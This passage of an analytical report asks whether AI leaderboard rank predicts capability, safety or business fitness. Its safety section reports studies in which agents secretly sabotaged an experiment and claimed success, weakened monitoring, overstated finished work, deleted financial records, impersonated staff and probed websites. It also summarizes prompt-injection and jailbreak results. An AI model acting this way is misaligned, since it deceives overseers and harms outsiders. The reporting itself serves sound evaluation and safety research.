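A lack of hard prompts can't explain why Fable 5.2 was clearly behind Gemini 4 Carbon, because it should leave the stronger model level or slightly ahead. Voters must have preferred Carbon's answers on at least some requests, either because Carbon is better at everyday chat or because they liked something the capability indexes don't measure. Fable's safeguards in biology and cybersecurity may also lose it some votes, but nobody has published a figure for this.

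### What voters miss in difficult work

Another possibility is that voters see plenty of answers to hard questions but can't tell which is better. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) grouped scored tests into underlying skills and compared scores for each skill with arena scores. The combined skill score correlated with the arena score at 0.73, but factual precision and deep reasoning correlated with it only weakly. The paper's explanation is that voters favor fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over qualities that take effort to check. The claim about brevity is doubtful, since longer answers win more votes on Arena.

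*DSArena* studies this problem in data analysis, where a report can have attractive charts and a faulty method. A user submits a dataset and a question, and two agents each write a report averaging 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 blind votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 78.6%.

Voters could also give reasons, and 1,751 votes included one. Of these, 61% cited completeness and 48% cited accuracy. Among the votes that cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first instead of Opus 5. Reports with more charts were also more likely to win. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, after the researchers adjusted for the two models and other features of the reports.

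The researchers then had three AI models judge 500 of the same pairs. Each agreed with the human voter about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, and the AI judges did so 57% of the time on average. The AI judges gave more weight to validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. Rankings based on their choices correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking from human votes on those pairs.

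In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. They chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while people chose it 40.5% of the time. This suggests that voters often miss, or don't much mind, weaknesses in method. But the AI judges had also decided which report was more correct, and nobody independently checked those decisions. With only 37 pairs, the human result is consistent with choosing at random.

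Automated judges disagree with human voters in chat too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare 22 models on 750 difficult or creative prompts. Leaderboards that use AI judges often save effort by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, and the researchers tried each of the 22 models as that opponent. On average, the resulting rankings put 74% of model pairs in the same order as Arena's ranking, and 95% in the same order as a ranking based on the same judge's verdicts on every possible pair.

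The fixed opponent therefore explains little of the disagreement with Arena. Most of it must come from the difference between the AI judge and human voters, or from the choice of prompts. The comparison doesn't show which ranking was more accurate.

### Different rankings, different abilities

The best-supported explanation is that the rankings measure different abilities. Text Arena and WebDev both rely on human votes, yet they rank Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 in opposite orders. If voters' poor judgment were the whole problem, the two leaderboards should have similar errors, although voters can spot a broken website more easily than a wrong fact.

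Votes and scored tests also agree more closely when they cover the same kind of work. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index because of its record mathematics score, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. On WebDev, Anthropic's models held the first three places in November.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests agents on computer-science research and development, gives a similar order. An agent's result depends on which parts of a task it does better than a human reference solution, and by how much. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. WebDev's voters ranked those three in the same order, with other models between them.

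Even two human-rated tests of visual programming can rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis has people rate interactive 3D scenes that models build. GPT-6.2 Astra led that ranking with 1,318 points to Fable 5.2's 1,271, but it trailed Fable 5.2 by 58 points on WebDev.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate. Choosing other fields could have changed which model ranked first.

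Smaller comparisons show how widely results can vary:

- *LivingArena* (2026) ranks models partly by how well they write questions that expose each other's weaknesses. Its ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.41 with Chatbot Arena and 0.31 with MMLU-Pro, a scored exam.
- *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tests models on dialogue games. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra came third in the English version but was 91st on LMArena. Across five models, the games still agreed with LMArena on eight of the ten possible pairs, compared with seven for GPQA Diamond and five for BrowseComp, a test of web research.
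- *DR-Arena* (2026) reports that two scored tests of web research had negative correlations with Arena's search leaderboard. The comparison covered very few models, so chance could be responsible.

In the first two results, the new tests agreed better with the votes than with the scored exams. This is some evidence against treating scored tests as the true measure of capability and votes as a poor substitute. But neither result is strong evidence, because the first covers only ten models and the second only five.

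A high place on a capability index, like a high arena rank, shows only that a model did better than most of its competitors. It doesn't prove that the model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

When models are close, the kind of work therefore matters more than a difference of a few places on Text Arena. On 18 November, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 ranked thirteenth there, above every OpenAI model. Four days later, the top ten on WebDev, the web programming leaderboard, included four OpenAI models and none from Meta.

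## Whether rank says anything about safety

People call an AI model safe for at least three reasons. It may refuse to help with something harmful, such as writing a phishing email. It may resist attack and stay within its permissions. Or it may lack dangerous capabilities, such as the skill to break into a website. A model can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. For example, it may be able to write working attack code but refuse to, or it may agree to everything but be too weak to do much harm.

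Specialized tests measure different aspects of safety. The index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Red-teaming tests how well a system resists people who attack it to find its weaknesses. Hacking exercises test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Text Arena does none of this, so a model's rank there is at most indirect evidence of its safety.

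### Two opposite readings of thirteenth place

Readers could draw opposite conclusions about safety from the same rank. They might infer from MAI-1-preview's debut in thirteenth place that it is less dangerous than the leaders because it is weaker, or that it is less safe because it is less refined. Both could be right, because the first conclusion is about dangerous capabilities and the second is about safeguards.

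A model with a much lower Arena score is less capable, but one that ranks only a dozen places lower may not be. A gap that small therefore can't support the argument that the lower-ranked model is less dangerous because it is weaker. In November 2026, every OpenAI model on Text Arena ranked below thirteenth place, including GPT-6 Astra, which had led Epoch's capability index when it came out.

The argument also requires lower-ranked models to be worse at dangerous tasks in particular, but a model well down the chat rankings can be among the better hackers. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a little-known hacking test unconnected to Arena, had AI agents attack 100 private practice targets. An agent got credit for a target only if it completed all four steps of the attack. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each.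 A week earlier, the best model from Grok's maker was 40th on Text Arena, and no DeepSeek model was in the first 19 places. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the successor to the model in thirteenth place, solved seven, though a low result could reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

Finally, the argument assumes that a less skilled model does less harm in use, but that depends on its safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to get past the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. A somewhat weaker model whose safeguards can be bypassed for $300 may be more dangerous than a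 stronger one whose safeguards hold.

The argument that a low-ranked model is less refined, and therefore less safe, rests on two weak premises. A low rank doesn't necessarily mean less refinement, because rank also depends on prompts, style and the number of entries from other companies. And the refinement that wins votes may not be the kind that makes a model safe. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempted attack gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon was third on Text Arena that month, and Astra was outside the top ten, if it was listed at all. This pair contradicts the argument, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

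### How voters treat refusals

A high rank is little evidence of good safeguards, because voters mostly penalize models for turning down harmful requests. In a 2025 study of nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Stefan Pasch trained a classifier to find refusals and to separate ethical ones from those that cited a technical limitation. Ethical refusals won far less often than ordinary answers, and less often than technical refusals. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

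A rough calculation shows how much refusals could lower a model's score. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3% of requests in Chatbot Arena's early data. Suppose two models are equally good, but one answers all of those requests while the other refuses them and loses every time. The refusing model's win rate falls from 50% to 48.5%, which is about 10 points on the arena scale. Around thirteenth place on Text Arena in November 2026, a 7-point drop was enough to lose nine places. The true drop is probably smaller, because some voters approve of such refusals and many rival models refuse as well. A model that also refuses harmless requests would lose more points.

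Some refusals have nothing to do with preventing harm and can deserve to lose, so a vote against a refusal is not always a vote against safety. In the 2025 Arena votes, *Who Defines "Best"?* found 22 refusals among 2,316 answers about political and historical disputes, and 17 of the refusals concerned China.

### When approval and good conduct parted

The problem became public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it strikingly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

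OpenAI said afterward that its usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also believed that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

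These ratings came from ChatGPT users, not Arena voters. Arena voters see a second answer beside the flattering one, which may make flattery easier to notice. But both kinds of feedback record whether someone liked an answer at the time, and a person who gets enthusiastic support for quitting her medication may be pleased with it for days.

### What a vote cannot see

Even a voter who cared only about safety would miss most of the failures that matter, some because they are too rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and in 1.8% it seriously overstated what it had accomplished, for example by saying an unfinished task was complete.

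Suppose a model fails badly in 2% of its battles and loses them all because every voter notices. Its score would be only 7 points below that of an otherwise equal rival that never fails.

| How often the model fails badly | Share of failures that voters notice | Cost in arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | All | 7 |
| 1 in 50 | One in ten | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 0.03 |

A failure that occurs in one session out of 10,000 could be disastrous if millions of people use the model. The leader on Text Arena had 4,273 votes in mid-November. If it had such a failure, there would be about a 65% chance that no voter had seen it.

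Other failures are hidden. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a simulated AI company, where each had to run a training experiment it had earlier objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's central data with zeros, let the job finish and reported that the job had completed successfully, so anyone judging by the report would have approved the work. The model admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

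Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. The other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs, though several of them interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another model might have interfered secretly in a different version. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also included a statement that it might be in a test.

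A voter is also the wrong judge when someone else bears the harm. In another of the simulations, the founder of a failing startup asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tell his investors how much money they would get back. The model sent 11 of them a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Until then it had done what he wanted, so he would have voted for it.

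Tests of AI agents have already affected outsiders. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a UK government cybersecurity exercise. The Mythos agent took most of these actions. Two months later, during another company's safety evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, who had no vote on how well the agents were doing their jobs. The agents reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).

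### Behavior under attack

Most people who visit Arena are not trying to break the models, so their votes can't show which ones resist attack. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. Participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks, which are hostile instructions meant to override an agent's own. More than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for instance by opening data it had no right to see or making an illicit payment.

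That is a success rate of about 3%, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, 10 attempts would succeed at least once 29% of the time, and 100 attempts 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but when the researchers tried a selection of the most effective attacks on 19 models, nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

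The agents' resistance had only a limited correlation with their capability, their size or the amount of computing they did before answering. Zou and colleagues didn't compare resistance with arena rank, but rank reflects general capability at best, so it is unlikely to predict resistance any better than capability does. The models date from 2025. One of the researchers, Matt Fredrikson, runs Gray Swan, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI systems need protection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the company has since restarted its contest for newer agents, with $300,000 in prizes.

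A highly ranked model can be far easier to attack than its competitors. DeepSeek's R1-0528 ranked close to the leaders on LMArena's web programming leaderboard in June 2025. That September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

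CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions could hijack agents during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. As a US agency, CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies, but its bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 8% and 94%.

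Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people can run them without the maker's external filters. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst in a new comparison of AI agents' behavior. A chat ranking lists open and closed models together, but a buyer who downloads an open model becomes responsible for protecting it.

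### Good work that leaks secrets

An agent can also be unsafe when nobody attacks it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a 2026 test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. They gave three agents 12 routine office and personal tasks that involved sensitive information. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it worked from included a reminder to consider suing that company.

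The institutes built separate versions of the test, and each ran every task ten times per agent. Another AI model checked each run against yes-or-no criteria, some about doing the job correctly and others about handling the data safely. The table shows the share of runs across all 12 tasks that met every criterion.

| Institute | Agent | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 54% | 49% | 19% |
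| Singapore | B | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| Singapore | C | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| Korea | A | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| Korea | B | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| Korea | C | 47% | 43% | 23% |

In Singapore's version of the test, agent B was best at the work and safest with the data. In Korea's version, agent A did slightly more of the work correctly than B but was much less safe. Since the agents changed order between versions, small differences in correctness are poor evidence of which agent is better, let alone which is safer.

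The gap between success and safety was widest on particular tasks. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. Agents A and C met every correctness criterion in all of their runs, but none of those runs was fully safe.

An agent can also appear safe because it fails at the task. If it never sends an email, it can't leak anything in it, so the institutes scored a safety criterion only if the agent had reached the relevant step. They didn't name the three models, so readers can't compare these results with arena ranks.

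### Arena's own safety rankings

Arena now measures some of this itself. On 8 October 2026, it launched its Alignment Index, which uses Agent Arena sessions to track failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", in which the agent presents unfinished work as finished. Data on these failures is much more relevant to safety than preference votes are, and it comes from real work instead of staged scenarios that a model might identify as tests.

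OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol led the index on its first day. Arena had added it only to the agent and web programming leaderboards, so it had no Text Arena rank for comparison. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, GPT-6.1 Sol at its "Max" setting was thirteenth, 246 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. That ranking does not take unauthorized actions into account, so thirteenth place for coding is compatible with first place for conduct, though the comparison is loose because the dates are six weeks apart.

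The Alignment Index is based on ordinary users' sessions, which limits what it can show about safety. These users seldom attack their own agents, so a good score is little evidence of how a model would behave under attack. The index can count only failures that leave a trace in the session. It also doesn't measure dangerous capability, so an agent that would help a criminal competently and honestly could score well.

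Arena addressed refusals more directly on 3 December, when it published a preview of an agent safety leaderboard. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from about 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in an isolated system with no internet access, and had other AI models judge whether the agent had really helped.

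| | Helped, per run | Helped at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 28.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 8.4% | |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |

The last column shows how much chance affects whether a model helps with a request. It doesn't measure the effect of persistence, because no person followed up after a refusal. If MiniMax had the same 44.2% chance of helping with every request, five runs would have produced help with about 95% of them. The actual figure was 68.3%, which implies that MiniMax refuses some requests quite consistently and helps with others most of the time.

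Agents often acted before considering the request. Agents that started by using a tool went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that started by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, an agent that eventually refused had already taken some action, though a user reading only the final message would see a refusal.

These results also show that a model's willingness to help with dangerous requests can differ from its skill. MiniMax agreed to such requests five times as often as Kimi but was, if anything, the less able hacker, solving nine targets in BB Arena's hacking test to Kimi's 12. Arena plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. Until then, the leaderboard leaves out most of the models at the top of Text Arena.

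### Where safety does follow capability

Some kinds of safety should improve as models get better. An agent can't follow a complicated privacy policy that it doesn't understand, and a careless one may expose data by accident. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. They warned that companies could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The finding also means that more capable models, which usually rank higher, do score better on those tests.

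Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports on agents that handle airline customers' requests under the company's rules. Among the eleven agents at the top of its safety table, the rank correlation between safety and accuracy is 0.84. Agents with accuracy above 50% had safety scores between 0.89 and 0.97, while the least accurate of the eleven, at 32%, scored 0.82.

Part of this agreement is built in, because an agent that breaks the airline's rules will often also fail the task. The table also has a harm score, on which higher is better. Its rank correlation with accuracy is only about 0.2, and the most accurate of the eleven agents had the worst harm score.

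Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA* shows no such pattern on general research tasks. Agents with 28.1% and 74.7% accuracy both had perfect safety scores. But the top eleven agents all scored 0.99 or 1.00, so the test gave them too few opportunities to misbehave for the scores to reveal differences in safety.

These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much can be inferred about safety from a rank. Arena scores had a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's capability index across 53 models. If an arena score is related to safety only through capability, its correlation with a safety test is 0.93 times that test's correlation with capability. The table applies this to a test as closely correlated with capability as the airline test and to one with a correlation of 0.2, chosen to illustrate a weak link. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

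| Safety test's correlation with capability | Higher-ranked model is safer: any two models | Higher-ranked model is safer: two models with similar arena scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 79% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 52% |

"Similar" means that the models' arena scores vary a quarter as much as those of the 53. The first- and thirteenth-placed models on Text Arena were 33 points apart in November 2026, so the last column fits that pair better. Even for rule-following, choosing by rank would identify the safer model only about three times in five, and for resistance to attack, close to half the time.

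Higher-ranked models are likely to be more capable of helping with dangerous tasks, since hacking and laboratory planning draw on the same skills as other difficult work. A model 200 places below the leader is very probably less able to help with an attack, but the model in thirteenth place may be just as able as the leader. Whether a model would help depends on its safeguards, which Text Arena's voters tend to mark down when they encounter them.

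## Whether rank predicts fitness for enterprise use

A travel company that wants an AI model to handle refund requests needs it to look up bookings, apply the refund policy correctly and give customers with the same problem the same answer. If the policy doesn't cover a case, the model's reply should state that instead of inventing a rule. The model must also reply before the customer gives up and cost less than the staff time it saves. The company's lawyers and security team will ask where customers' data goes and whether the supplier can withdraw the model.

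A vote on Text Arena provides evidence about few of these requirements.

| What the business needs | What a Text Arena vote records |
|---|---|
| Success on its own tasks | A preference on someone else's task |
| Consistent results | One answer from each model |
| Few invented facts | Only the errors that the voter notices |
| Low cost | Nothing |
| Speed | Very little, unless waiting annoys the voter |
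| Reliable use of tools | Very little (Agent Arena measures this separately) |
| Security | Almost nothing |
| Acceptable contract terms | Nothing |

Arena lists a price and a license beside many of its scores, but neither affects the rank.

Rank alone doesn't show whether a model is fit for business use or which model a company should buy. When MAI-1-preview debuted in thirteenth place, Microsoft AI offered API access only to trusted testers who applied, so most companies couldn't have bought it whatever its rank.

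### The price of first place

On 18 November 2026, the Text Arena leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Muse Spark 1.2, in thirteenth place, cost $1.25 and $4.25. The leader's expected win rate was 55%.

The price difference depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. A company that summarizes long documents, with ten input tokens for each output token, would pay 1.8 times as much for the leader. With three output tokens for each input token, it would pay 2.3 times as much.

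Token prices can also mislead, because some models use more tokens than others on the same task. Arena's software ranking of 22 November gives the median cost per task. Gemini 4 Neon has a lower token price than Gemini 4 Carbon but costs $0.08 per task, compared with $0.05 for Carbon and about $0.01 for Muse Spark 1.2. For a company with 250,000 such tasks a day, choosing Carbon over Muse Spark would add about $10,000 a day, or $3.7 million a year.

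That may still be worth paying if Carbon fails less often. The more expensive model is the better purchase when

extra cost per task < (its success rate − the cheaper model's success rate) × cost of one failure

With an extra cost of $0.04 per task, the break-even points are:

| Cost of one failure | How much more often the expensive model must succeed |
|---|---|
| $0.40 (an automatic check catches it and tries again) | 10 percentage points |
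| $4 (an employee spends several minutes on it) | 1 point |
| $40 (the company refunds the wrong customer) | 0.1 points |

When failures are expensive, a slightly more reliable model is worth a higher price. The cheaper model is the better choice if it succeeds about as often on the company's tasks, or if failures cost little to catch and correct.

The win rate doesn't show which case applies. If voters judged only whether each answer succeeded, and called a tie when both did or neither did, a 55% win rate would mean that the leader succeeded about 9 percentage points more often. But voters also reward tone and pick a winner when both answers succeed, so the true difference on refund requests could be zero, or Muse Spark could be ahead.

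Lower-ranked models can be even better value elsewhere. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked thirteenth for software, 20 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, and should win 47% of their battles. Its tokens cost less than a tenth as much as Carbon's, and Arena recommended it as a "daily driver". In an earlier list of the best models at each price, Arena put Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash 31 points behind Claude Fable 5, at about 1/190 of the price.

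### How often models guess

A model that invents a refund rule can cost the company more than one that passes the question to an employee. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the Intelligence Index, directly tests models' tendency to invent answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 economically important topics.

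The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, so a buyer needs the figure for the setting it will use.

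A knowledgeable model can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, was about 57%.

Suppose a more cautious model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%. Per 100 questions, it would give fewer than two wrong answers, compared with Fable's 12, but also 19 fewer right answers. The cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is likely for refunds or legal advice, and less likely for brainstorming.

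A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't prove quality. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The test measures what a model knows without help, whereas the travel company would give the model its refund policy to read. The company would need to check separately whether the model invents rules that aren't in the policy.

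On this measure, the Text Arena leader was a good choice. Claude Opus 5.5, ranked four places lower, was more than four times as likely to guess, although the two models should win almost equally often when matched against each other.

### Getting it right every time

A voter sees one answer from each model, but a business may send the same kind of request thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an unusual formatting rule, with four versions of each. People solved the original versions about 91% of the time without tools.

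The researchers, who work at Google, gave each version to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would succeed on a single try and how often it would succeed on all 16 tries, four for each version. The table compares five models from the top of their ranking and Text Arena's. The fourth column shows what the 16-try figure would be if errors were independent.

| Model | Text Arena, 22 November | One try | 16 tries, if errors were independent | 16 tries, measured |
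|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Outside the top ten | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |

Small differences between models on one try became large over 16 tries. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to succeed. The most consistent of the 18 models ranked lowest of these five on Text Arena, if Arena listed it at all.

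The measured figures are much better than those that assume independent errors, because errors cluster on particular prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it got right only some of the time. A company can find the consistent failures by testing each prompt once, and then send such cases to an employee, but the intermittent ones may not appear until a customer encounters them.

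A model's result on one version of a question is also a poor predictor of its results on the others. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the other three, and in most of the tasks that the leading models failed, only one version caused failures. The travel company should therefore test several wordings of each common request.

These rates exaggerate how often the models would fail in an ordinary office. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine most consistent models succeeded on all 16 tries for between 83% and 97% of text-only tasks.

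Reducing a model's effort to save money can also make it less consistent. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its 16-try figure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A company that chooses Carbon for its rank at high effort, then runs it at low effort, gets a less reliable product.

### Leading models at real work

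Jobs with several steps leave more room for failure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models in October 2026 on tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

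Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models saved 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Anyone using its report would have had to know the subject well enough to spot the mistake.

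The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard when Hong tested them in November. But a model that is unfit for one job can be fit for another in the same office. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Results on freelance work are worse. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects was at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5, which was also first on Text Arena in early September 2026, had the highest rate, at 15.8%. The highest rate was 2.5% when the test was introduced. Many of the projects involve video, audio or architectural drawings, so the figure is little evidence of how well a model would handle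 refund requests. But it shows that the top-ranked chat model can fail at most of the work in another field.

Arena voters judge a model's reply, which may not matter at all in office processes. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes more than 600 tasks in simulated companies, where an agent works with customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets. The agent's score depends only on whether the company's data ended up correct, not on its reply. On human-resources tasks, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43%, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 39%.

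A highly capable model may also be too slow. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to earn its record score on the Intelligence Index. It took more than four minutes to begin its answer. Those tasks are unusually hard, and Anthropic sells a version that runs 2.5 times as fast for double the price, according to Mowshowitz. Even so, the delay would be too long for a customer waiting for a refund, though 45 minutes may not matter for an overnight review of legal documents.

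### How companies choose

The best recent evidence on how companies choose models comes from a political investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months examining why American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that businesses chose these models for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

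IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of the three companies in the investigation:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 families of them at a computing and operating cost of at least $5,000 each.
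- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

Airbnb's choice shows that a high rank may matter little for routine work, such as summarizing support calls. On 18 November, the highest-placed Alibaba model with an open license was 97th on Text Arena, 85 points behind the leader. At that gap, the leader should win 62% of battles between them. Airbnb's customized models have no rank, because Arena lists only models that the public can use.

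Companies also valued control over the model. A company that has downloaded a model can adapt it to its own data and keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. But the committees found that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

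Replacing a model can also take months. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one that was part of a larger system, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If the top-ranked model changes every few weeks, a company that needs six months to switch can't keep up with the ranking.

Three companies can't represent American business, and the committees chose them because they used Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen also wanted to discourage companies from using these models. They proposed keeping them out of federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, so a company with government contracts may have to reject a model that suits it in every other way. But the chairmen's political aim makes the finding about the models' usefulness more credible, since they had little reason to exaggerate it.

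### A buyer's own test

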